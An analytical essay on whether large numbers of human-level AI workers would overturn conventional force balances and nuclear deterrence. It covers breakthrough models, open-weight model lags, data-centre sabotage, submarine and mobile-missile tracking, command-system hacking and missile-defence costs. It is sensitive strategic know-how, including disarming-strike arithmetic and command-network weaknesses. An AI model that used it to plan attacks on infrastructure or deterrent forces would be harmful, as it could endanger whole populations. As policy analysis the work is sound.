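Steckler expects a total war against a major power to remove many of these barriers. Congress would pass budgets quickly and officials would cut procedures, as they did after Pearl Harbor, when the government set up the War Production Board within weeks. Military culture would change more slowly, after early losses. Ukraine has reduced testing and approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks.

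Ukraine can do this partly because its drones are cheap. If one fails, soldiers stop using it and try another. The same approach to bombers or missile defences could be disastrous. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before finishing its tests, and lost more of the aircraft to engine problems than to enemy fire.

Missing parts are also little easier to replace when the need is urgent. Ukraine has spent years trying to stop using Chinese drone components and still depends on some. Even existing weapons can take a long time to introduce. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine F-16 fighters, which had been in service for decades, but the first did not arrive until August 2024. Pilots then needed several more months to fly them consistently.

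A large AI workforce could have very different effects in short and long wars. In a war lasting three months, it would mostly have to work with the weapons and training that existed at the start. In a war lasting five years, the state could turn its AI labour into new designs, factories and tactics, if it could obtain the materials.

### Danzig's case for assimilation

Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends less on the technology than "on the assimilation process". The history of electricity partly supports this view. Factories at first used electric power just to replace a central steam engine, and gained more after they reorganised the work around it. An army that gives every officer an AI assistant but keeps its old procedures may be at the same early stage.

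Danzig's argument is weaker for software than for weapons. Maven's user base grew about fivefold in sixteen months. Steckler also expects purely digital tools to be easier to build and spread than drones. Intelligence analysis and hacking could therefore benefit from millions of AI workers well before tank battalions or shipyards do.

AI workers could do some of the assimilation by writing manuals, connecting old databases, running simulations and answering soldiers' questions at any hour. Getting commanders to trust new software is harder. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, an American warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. The update was already available, so more AI programmers would not have helped. Realistic exercises beforehand might have helped, but they take ships and crews away from other duties.

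## Whether numbers would overturn conventional force balances

Even after an army learns to use its AI workers, it has to beat an enemy that has also been learning. In a war without nuclear weapons, the result would depend largely on whether military output keeps growing with the number of workers (the third premise) and whether the rival can match or counter them in time (the fourth). A model of ground invasion shows that extra forces can make a large difference at first and then almost none.

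### Ten points on a front

Garfinkel and Dafoe built this model alongside the one for software flaws. The front has *N* points where an attack might come. No more than *M* units can usefully fight at one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than *B* times as many units as the defender has there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its *D* units evenly, while the attacker packs its units into as few points as possible. If it can fill *n* points, the force that gets through is:

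units through = *n* × (*M* − *B* × *D* ÷ *N*)

A result below zero means nothing gets through. An old military rule of thumb sets *B* at three, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's example uses two, with ten points and a limit of one unit per point. The table shows the results when both sides have equal forces.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers lost at each point attacked | Units that break through |
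|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

When each side has one unit, the attacker outnumbers the defender ten to one at the point it chooses, and most of its force gets through. A second unit each lets the attacker strike a second point, which more than makes up for the stronger defence at the first. As both forces grow further, the attacker can fit only one unit at a point, while the number of defenders there keeps increasing. When each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker loses everything it sends. The software model shows the same offensive-then-defensive scaling.

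The two-state case is about a lead, so it matters more what happens when only the attacker grows.

| Defending units | Units through with equal forces | With twice the defender's force | With ten units or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a thin defence, a larger army gets much more force through. But ten units fill the whole front, so an attacker with a hundred does no better than one with ten. Once the defender has five units, no numerical lead helps the attacker.

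That last result depends on the model allowing only one round of fighting. In reality, an attacker with a hundred units could send a second wave through the hole the first had made, and the defender would have to bring in reinforcements before it arrived. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that allowing for reinforcements did not change the basic pattern, but they did not explore repeated rounds in depth. A very large lead is probably worth more than the table suggests.

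The historical cases fit reasonably well with the idea that larger forces on both sides eventually favour the defender. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, France's border fortifications, which did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap. In 1944 the Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many possible landing sites, then massed at five beaches in Normandy. They still suffered several times more casualties than the defenders, and one beach became so congested that more troops would have been little use. Stephen Biddle and others published a much more detailed model in 1991, which has several dozen parameters and gives the same result.

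### What AI workers would change at the front

AI workers in a data centre are not units in this model, but they could change its other terms. The attacker's planners might copy the Normandy deception on a larger scale. If they made 20 points look plausible instead of ten, five defending units would average a quarter of a unit at each point, and 2.5 of the five attacking units would get through instead of none. AI hackers might have a similar effect. If they cut off two of the five defending units for long enough, two of the five attacking units would get through.

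AI analysts could help the defender just as much. When two units attack two of the ten points, a defender who knows which two needs only one unit, split between them, instead of the five it would need to cover all ten. Better targeting would also make it more dangerous for an attacker to mass its troops. If accurate fire halved the number of attacking troops that could gather at one point, 2.5 defending units could hold the whole front.

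The side with more AI workers gains most if it can hide its own preparations and see the enemy's. Hiding seems to need fewer workers than finding, so even a large lead in numbers might not let it do both. Cheap drones let both sides cover more of the front, which pushes the contest towards saturation. The largely static front in Ukraine is consistent with this, though it also has other causes.

### Weisiger's case for limited gains

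The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a model. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that advanced AI would bring real military benefits but would not give its first owner easy victories over a capable opponent. His essay is about AI that makes better and faster decisions than people, so each of his arguments needs checking against AI that is only as good as people but far more numerous.

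He begins by arguing that even a perfect intelligence cannot predict with certainty what an army will do if it varies its plans. If a general picks one of ten crossing points at random and keeps the choice secret, extra analysts cannot improve the forecast, just as they cannot tell a launcher from a perfect decoy. An enemy could also exploit the blind spots that copies of one model share. But more weapons can partly make up for a lack of foresight, since a state with enough drones to guard all ten crossings does not need to predict which one the general will use.

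Dispersion is another obstacle. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. AI could find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects heavy losses even there. Large numbers of skilled AI pilots weaken this argument somewhat, because spreading out makes each soldier a poor target for a million-dollar missile but not for a $700 drone. A state could therefore wear down a dispersed army, but to hold the ground it would still have to move forces across it under fire.

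Weisiger also expects opponents to find countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jammers and nets. But a lead in numbers could matter more in this contest than he allows. If a state fields a new kind of drone every six weeks and its rival takes four weeks to counter each one, the state has an edge two-thirds of the time. With more AI programmers, it might field one every three weeks and always have an edge. If the rival then cut its response time to one week, the state would have an edge only a third of the time. The rival would need enough programmers to respond that quickly, but not necessarily as many as the leader.

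His strongest argument is about resupply. Any system that gives one side an advantage becomes a target, so an army has to keep replacing its best equipment. An army that added AI operators without adding factories would run out of drones sooner.

Battlefield victory may not achieve a government's political aims. The United States failed in Afghanistan and Iraq despite having ample military power. Weisiger suspects that AI propaganda might harden resistance, because people would distrust any message that suited the occupier. He does not consider that millions of AI translators, administrators and surveillance analysts could make an occupation cheaper to run, though they would not make the occupied population want it. The objection matters less for limited aims, such as sinking a fleet or seizing an island with few inhabitants.

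Weisiger's conclusion applies to wars between advanced armed forces. He thinks AI would widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, which was already large when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. A hundredfold lead in AI workers is most plausible over a state with few chips of its own, and such a state may also lack the defences his argument depends on.

### Winning before the rival adapts

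A short war might end before the defender develops countermeasures. Germany defeated France in 1940 in about six weeks. Major changes to long-range drones in Ukraine take four to six weeks, so a defender facing an equally fast offensive might finish its countermeasures only as the war ended.

The political scientist James Fearon describes how AI could overturn a conventional force balance in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If one state could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's communications, sensors and targeting, its conventional forces would become much more powerful, at least for a while. Better targeting might also help China disable American forces in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon cites Azerbaijan's conquest of Nagorno-Karabakh as a case where early use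 of drones helped a state take territory.

In a 2025 paper, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang consider the possibility of "subnuclear dominance", in which a state with a decisive lead in AI could overpower its rivals without using nuclear weapons. They treat both the capability of a state's AI and the number of its chips as sources of power. Their most alarming claims concern superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so those claims do not carry over directly to large numbers of human-level AIs.

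Fearon doubts that such an advantage would last. He guesses that the technology would favour defence once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. Hacking could also make governments more cautious, because a general who cannot tell whether the enemy has hacked the army's systems has less confidence in any complicated plan, including a surprise attack. Germany's 1940 campaign was a gamble, as Weisiger notes. French and British commanders could have cut off the advancing army if they had recognised the plan sooner. A million AI planners might find the best plan available, but they could not assure their government that it was safe.

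A quick victory seems possible if a successful large cyber operation coincides with a well-prepared invasion and the defence is not yet saturated, but few attackers would know in advance that all these conditions would be met.

### How long a lead in quality lasts

The attacker also has to act while it still has the lead. One way to estimate how quickly AI quality spreads is to compare the best closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone, including a rival government, can download.

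| Source and measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, average in early 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | 3 months |

The general figure for early 2026 comes from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI, tested hacking ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a general index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched what the best public closed model had achieved 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's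 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The leading open-weight models are capable enough to be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Barry ranked highest, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users.

These gaps may understate a government's lead, because they are measured from the day a closed model became public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an army could keep its best system secret for even longer. The gap in hacking is also wider than the gap in general ability. But the lead could be smaller than these gaps suggest, because a rival government might have stolen a closed model or trained a better one than its companies have released.

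If both states cap their AI at human level, the trailing state reaches the cap a few months after the leader and then matches it. With a six-month lead, the leading state could search an enemy's software for flaws and break into many of its networks, but it could not develop a missile, which could need three years of physical work even with unlimited AI engineers.

### Computing power takes longer to match

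Once both sides have equally good AI, how much each can do with it depends on its computing power and factories, which can't be copied like software. Epoch AI's data show the American lead in computing power growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States obtained 78% of the world's new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. The report attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

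China would need about twenty months of growth to reach America's present total, but America's capacity is growing too. If China's capacity grew fivefold a year and America's grew 3.3-fold, the world rate that Emberson measured, China would take nearly five years to close a sevenfold gap. A lead in numbers could therefore last much longer than a lead in quality.

How much a lead in numbers matters depends on the job. Examining everything that American sensors collect might take 930,000 analysts, and China could supply that many with 1% to 7% of the AI workers its new hardware could run. Once both sides can examine all their material, a sevenfold lead adds little to the leader's picture of the battlefield. It would be worth more for attacks on thousands of civilian networks or for weapons research, which are less likely to run out of useful work. The fourth premise therefore looks fairly strong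 for these jobs but weaker for intelligence, where a rival can cancel most of the value of the leader's numbers without matching them.

Manufacturing could favour China. Fearon expects the largest military effects of AI to go to whoever uses it to make the defence industry far more productive, and he thinks success at this depends more on government and society than on AI. China has fewer AI chips than the United States but controls much of the supply of drone parts. If other countries can match the best AI within months, the United States might have too few drones for its AI operators, and China too few operators for its drones. China could handle its shortage more easily, because simpler autopilots could stand in for the missing operators.

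### Data centres as targets

A state cannot easily hide ten million AI workers, whereas a human intelligence service can send its staff home. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 giant sites, running or under construction in July 2026, had a combined capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Three of the 60 largest sites were in China.

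An average site of this kind would hold about 200,000 H100 equivalents, enough to run three million AI workers at the earlier rate of about 15 per chip. One successful attack could therefore remove more analysts than any army has ever employed. Such sites cannot move and need a lot of electricity, so an enemy could also attack their power lines, transformers or cooling.

Destroying a whole AI workforce would be difficult because, if the 60 sites hold 27% of the computing power, the other 73% is elsewhere. The model survives if one copy does, and that copy can run on other suitable chips. If the armed forces used only 5% of the country's inference chips and the government could take over any that survived an attack, an enemy would have to destroy more than 95% of them before the military ran short. A state that had already given most of its chips to the armed forces would not have this reserve.

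But moving the work takes time, so the delay that Pruet and colleagues call Compute Mobilization Latency would matter again after every attack. Lost chips might be impossible to replace during a war over Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips.

### Sabotage before the war

A state that feared a rival's growing AI workforce might sabotage it before any war began. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on mutual assured destruction, states are deterred from aggressive bids to dominate through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage their projects. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, says the attacks could begin with hacking data centres and extend to strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.

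According to IAPS, the argument assumes that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, and that China would attack to avoid this. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States would have to prefer giving up some AI development to fighting a war. These assumptions are even less plausible when the threat is a larger workforce of human-level AI. A state that expects to fall behind in code-breaking or drone planning has much less reason to risk a war than one that expects to lose its independence.

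*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, rejects the proposal on other grounds. Threats to attack a great power's data centres may not be credible, and there could be hundreds of targets. States would also lack a clear threshold for acting. A threshold based on the number of AIs would be even harder to set, because no distinct event marks the growth of an AI workforce from nine million to ten million. The essay recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

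A more basic worry is that leaders who cannot see what a rival's AI workers are doing might attack over a danger that does not exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe AI can do than on what it can actually do. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential, though companies looking for investors have an incentive to do so. He also points out that China may prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would destroy something it hoped to use.

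### Gradual gains and sudden ones

Pruet and colleagues expect a trailing state to be patient when its rival's gains are gradual and more dangerous when they are abrupt. Suppose that attacking the rival's data centres would bring the trailing state a loss of 30, on some scale of national loss. If the rival's gains are gradual and waiting would bring a loss of only 10, waiting is better. If the gains are abrupt and waiting brings a 50% chance of losing 100, the expected loss is 50, and an attack that is certain to work looks better.

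But the attack might fail. With a 40% chance of success, the trailing state would lose 30 by attacking and still face 60% of the expected loss of 50, for a total of 60. Waiting would again be better. In this example, attacking is better only when its chance of success is above 60%.

Adding more AIs should usually increase military advantage gradually, but Pruet and colleagues describe a possible exception. Some military moves, such as an advance that leaves an army without supplies, seem attractive until a planner looks far enough ahead to see the trap. A state whose planners can look one step past the trap can set it for an enemy whose planners can't see it, so the benefit of deeper planning would arrive suddenly.

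Adding planners extends how far ahead a military can plan, but only slowly. If each step offers ten choices, looking one step further means examining ten times as many sequences, so a hundredfold lead in AI workers adds only two steps. Skilled planners would see further than this because they ignore most bad choices. Even so, a military with a hundredfold lead over an equally skilled rival would probably surprise it only occasionally, and a rival that learned from the first surprise would be harder to trap again.

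### Riding out the danger

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The plan does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down. It draws partly on the Cold War, when both superpowers made their nuclear forces harder to destroy and so reduced the temptation to strike first.

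The leader could make itself more resilient by spreading its AI workers across many sites, keeping spare transformers and practising moving work between data centres. The trailing state's chance of a successful attack might then fall below the 60% that made it worthwhile. Unlike extra missiles, most of these measures would not threaten anyone. Better ways to identify saboteurs would also help, because threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous.

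The second part of the plan would also reduce the value of a lead in numbers. Even without equal computing power, a smaller state that could detect massed drones, restore its networks quickly and keep enough troops along its front would have less to fear from a rival's next million AI workers, and less reason to attack the data centres that run them.

Both parts cost money before anyone knows whether they are needed. Mueller warns that protecting one part of the AI industry may achieve little if an attacker can attack another, and that private companies may resist duplicate sites and stricter security because these make them less efficient. Someone would also have to decide who pays for a spare data centre that is usually idle. If a company rented it out to cover the cost, the government would have to take it back from the customers in the first days of a war.

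## Whether numbers would overturn nuclear deterrence

A state strong enough to win any conventional battle would still have reason to hold back against an enemy with nuclear weapons. Even if it could not win a war, the weaker side could deter an attack with a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack for it to retaliate with devastating force.

In March 2026 the 80,000 Hours podcast interviewed Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, about whether AI could take that capability away. They draw on the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who held that bargaining between nuclear powers depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more about the outcome and will accept a greater risk of escalation. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the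 United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea, yet Washington has little power to make either country give way on matters it considers vital. Ten million AI analysts would widen the gap in strength, but they would not make a president more willing to lose a city.

Nuclear weapons do not deter everything. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They expect that a state with a large lead in AI could win more proxy wars even if its rivals' nuclear arsenals remained intact. To threaten a nuclear rival's own territory or government, that state would first have to destroy the rival's weapons, block the orders to fire them or intercept them in flight.

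### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose the weaker state has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, and on average one survives.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
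| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

Extra warheads help an attacker only against launchers it has found. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, firing three at each launcher raises the chance to 99.9%. But if the attacker has located only 95 of 100 launchers, the other five survive however many warheads it has, so analysts who could find those five would help it more than another thousand missiles.

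In practice, the outcomes would not be independent. If the launchers were in ten groups of ten, and each group either survived or was destroyed together, the chance of destroying all 100 would rise from 37% to 90%. The average number of survivors would still be one, but any failure would leave at least ten. If one weakness in the plan affected all 100, the attacker would have a 99% chance of complete success and a 1% chance of destroying nothing. Relying on copies of one AI model makes the outcomes more correlated, because the copies share blind spots.

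The attacker also cannot rehearse the strike, so it cannot be sure of its estimates. Suppose its staff calculates a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a 10% chance that the enemy has deceived them and the true figure is 90%. The average number of surviving launchers then rises from 0.1 to about 1.1, and almost all of that risk comes from the possible deception. Having more analysts check the same images might not reduce the chance of being deceived.

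How many surviving launchers an attacker could tolerate is a political question. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that at most one survives is about 74%, and that at most two survive about 92%. A surviving launcher might be a truck with a single missile or a submarine with as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. Most academics hold that if even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so devastating that destroying the other 90% would achieve little. Supporters of "damage limitation", long the policy of the US government, see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that American nuclear strategy still rests partly on the premise that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war, which Ronald Reagan denied.

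Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, because physics and cheap countermeasures favour the side hiding its weapons. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article for the magazine AI Frontiers, Pimpale (2026) argues instead that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, covers the technology in detail.

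### Tracking submarines

Radar cannot penetrate seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far in it. Modern submarines make so little noise that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. China and Russia keep theirs closer to home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them.

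Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects such submarines to remain reliable second-strike weapons for the next 20 years and beyond. One reason is that submarine-detection software can produce too many false alarms, since it may have to classify sounds as targets or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. To keep the alarms manageable, operators have to make the software less sensitive, and it then misses quiet submarines. Extra analysts could check more alarms but, as with decoys, they could not supply information the recording lacks.

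The submarine also moves, and may slip into an area that the hunters have already searched. A standard formula for random searches gives:

chance of detection = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>

Here *t* is the time spent searching and *T* is the time the hunters need to cover the whole area once. The chance of detection is 63% after one full coverage and 95% after three, and it never reaches 100%. With ten submarines at sea and a 95% chance of detecting each, the chance of detecting all ten is about 60%, and the attacker must still know where they all are when the strike begins. Doubling the number of underwater drones halves *T*, but adding analysts does not change it.

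Pimpale agrees that no single technology would make the oceans transparent, and proposes combining several. Much of the work is software, such as separating faint signals from noise, merging data from different sensors and steering underwater drones, and AI workers should be good at it. The sensors have harder limits. A submarine's magnetic signature weakens with the cube of distance, so extending the 6-kilometre range of an advanced Chinese detector to 60 kilometres would take a thousandfold gain in sensitivity. Laser light from satellites reaches submarines down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud or ice. Satellite radar might detect wakes, though it works best when a submarine is shallow or moving fast.

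Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could build a useful system for tracking submarines in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven, so the rival's fleet could be vulnerable in between. But Stefanick argues that sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters, so China and Russia could use them to detect the American submarines hunting theirs before anyone could use them to search whole oceans.

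The Cold War offers some support both to the view that large numbers of AIs would overturn nuclear deterrence and to the view that they would not. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

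Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress. Undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to reach by the time the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines retired, and that submarine would not yet have made its first deployment.

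This thought experiment depends on better sensors, which more analysts studying data from today's sensors would not produce. Millions of AI researchers might develop them, but under the bottleneck formula a tenfold speedup is possible only if sea trials and other physical work take up less than a tenth of the time. One possible route is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI was showing promise in the search for one but had produced no confirmed breakthrough when Pruet and colleagues wrote. A century of progress would presumably also include better decoys and quieter submarines.

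### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on trucks, and a shortage of analysts to find these launchers has probably protected them. Winter-Levy believes the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepts of the launchers than its analysts can examine.

Faster analysis shrinks the area an attacker has to hit. Suppose a truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, and the attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive. If analysts need 30 minutes to spot the truck in an image, it could be anywhere within an area of about 2,200 square kilometres when the missile lands. Cutting the analysis to three minutes reduces this to about 240. Instant analysis would reduce it only to about 140, because the truck keeps moving while the missile flies. To shrink the area further, the attacker would need faster missiles or a way to redirect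 them in flight.

Analysts also cannot see a truck when no satellite is overhead. According to Pimpale, radar satellites currently pass over a given area about every 30 minutes, although the United States plans to start launching a constellation for continuous tracking in 2028. Continuous tracking is limited by the number of satellites, and Pimpale thinks a constellation that could follow trucks across an entire country is already possible without AI.

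The defender has cheap countermeasures. Pimpale estimates that within months it could cover roads with metal mesh that blocks radar and cloth that blocks cameras, or send out decoy trucks. The attacker might then use satellites that detect exhaust fumes, and the defender might respond with sealed tunnels or electric trucks. Pimpale thinks these measures could save the launchers but would turn a cheap, mobile force into an expensive one confined to a few tunnels.

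Pimpale's case is stronger for a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep most of these trucks in garrisons at known locations. Finding them would then take very few analysts. Hiding months of preparation across several military services would be the hard part, since a single leak could send the trucks onto the roads and the submarines to sea.

Recent wars show that mobile forces have become easier to hunt. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's Operation Rising Lion, which significantly reduced Iran's ability to launch missiles in retaliation, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers. It also warns that China's reliance on fixed silos leaves its forces more vulnerable than one would expect from their numbers. But neither campaign disarmed its target, and Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at its neighbours in 2026.

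### Attacking command systems

An attacker that cannot destroy every nuclear weapon might try to block the order to use them. Extra human-level AI workers could help most directly with this approach, because looking for software flaws is computer work.

Hackers would have to break into very unusual networks. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in the American network, and nuclear states use different software and radio frequencies as backups. Goldstein and Salib note that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and that much of the technology would be familiar to an engineer from the 1950s. Hackers could still attack the systems that carry launch orders. But they could not test their malware on the real network without risking detection, and a detected test might look like the start of a war. If they tested it on a replica instead, the replica would be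 only as accurate as their intelligence about the network.

Hackers cannot reach some parts of the system. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and an attacker who knows exactly where they are may still be unable to destroy them. Pimpale concludes that missile silos would be difficult to cut off if a state had buried enough spare cables.

Even complete success might only delay retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass launch authority to local commanders if the leadership is dead.

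A short delay could still help an attacker. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. If the attacker confused the warning system for another ten minutes, the target state might lose most of its silos. Its submarines at sea would be safe unless the attacker had also found them.

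### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence would have to stop whatever the first strike missed. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each of ten warheads, it would have about a 66% chance of stopping all ten. If it fired one at each of 44 warheads, about 20 would get through. These figures leave out decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. AI workers could write better software for telling decoys from warheads, but Winter-Levy notes that an enemy has a strong incentive to hide or falsify the data needed to train it.

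Pimpale's plan relies on about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would ram missiles soon after launch. It assumes they would cost about $20 billion in total, or $200,000 each. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, give figures that make this look far too low. They use a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which they consider an unlikely best case. At that price, 100,000 would cost $130 billion before launch. They cite an estimate that the part that hits the missile weighs 95 kilograms with its fuel. Launching 100,000 of those at the commercial price of $4,200 a kilogram would cost about $40 billion, even without the boosters and the satellites that carry them. At SpaceX's reported cost, it would be about $8 billion. About a fifth of the constellation would also need replacing every year.

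Physics determines how many interceptors are needed. Each one has to reach the missile while its engines are still burning, so its range is roughly:

range = interceptor speed × (burn time − reaction time)

An interceptor that flies at 4 kilometres a second and launches 30 seconds after a missile can hit it from up to 640 kilometres away if the missile burns for 190 seconds. If the missile burns for only 100 seconds, the range falls to 280 kilometres. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its range, so defending against the faster-burning missile takes about five times as many interceptors. Stein and colleagues calculate that stopping four fast-burning missiles from one North Korean base would take more than 5,000 interceptors.

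Cutting the reaction time from 45 seconds to 15 would more than double the area each interceptor covers against the faster missile. But that requires better sensors and automatic decisions, and adding human-level workers would contribute little. The enemy could also shoot at the constellation. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors, though Stein and colleagues think the anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are much more expensive.

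Pimpale replies that the defence would face only the few dozen warheads left after a mostly successful strike. That is much easier, but still demanding. If 20 warheads survived and the defence had a 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 36%.

### Can cheap engineers change the price of deterrence?

Pimpale's broader argument is that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop, by automating design, management and testing paperwork. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender can't keep up with the attacker. If an interceptor cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, it would make sense to keep building interceptors.

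The AI in this scenario is close to human level. It can do most programming and routine office work around the clock and faster than a person. Because the AI is not necessarily superintelligent, the argument is a serious test of what an advantage in numbers can achieve.

The example needs costs to fall to a tenth, but the evidence supports a smaller saving. At two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, the direct cost of products and launches makes up 31% to 51% of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall to between about a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, direct costs would also have to fall by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Some direct costs would fall, because they include white-collar work and components whose prices reflect their makers' research costs. For example,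 a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand. But Pimpale acknowledges that mass production depends on unwritten practical knowledge, and calls this a central uncertainty.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, which requires the stronger state to have better AI. If both states have equally good AI, as in the two-state case, the weaker one also has cheap AI engineers, and it needs fewer of them to hide its nuclear weapons than the stronger state needs to find them.

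More AI workers alone could search existing images faster, plan the strike, look for flaws in command software and improve missile guidance. Pimpale thinks better guidance could allow warheads small enough to reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken the taboo against using them. Submarine tracking and missile defence need sensors, satellites and interceptors that are still too few or, in some cases, do not exist yet. AI researchers might help invent them, but then the attacker would be relying on better technology that took years to build.

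One advantage of massed analysis over new hardware is that it may be harder to detect. Rivals can see a state filling the oceans with sensors and have time to respond, but Winter-Levy warns that they might not notice a sudden improvement in how the state processes data it already has. For a while, they could be vulnerable without knowing it. The attacker's president would still have to trust an untested claim that AI workers had found every weapon, and Lalwani doubts that any president would accept it without question.

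### What fear of a first strike could do

Governments may react to a disarming capability before anyone has it. A state that fears losing its second strike can build more weapons. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 launchers to 200 cuts its chance of destroying them all from 37% to 13%. The rival may see this buildup as preparation for an attack and expand its own forces.

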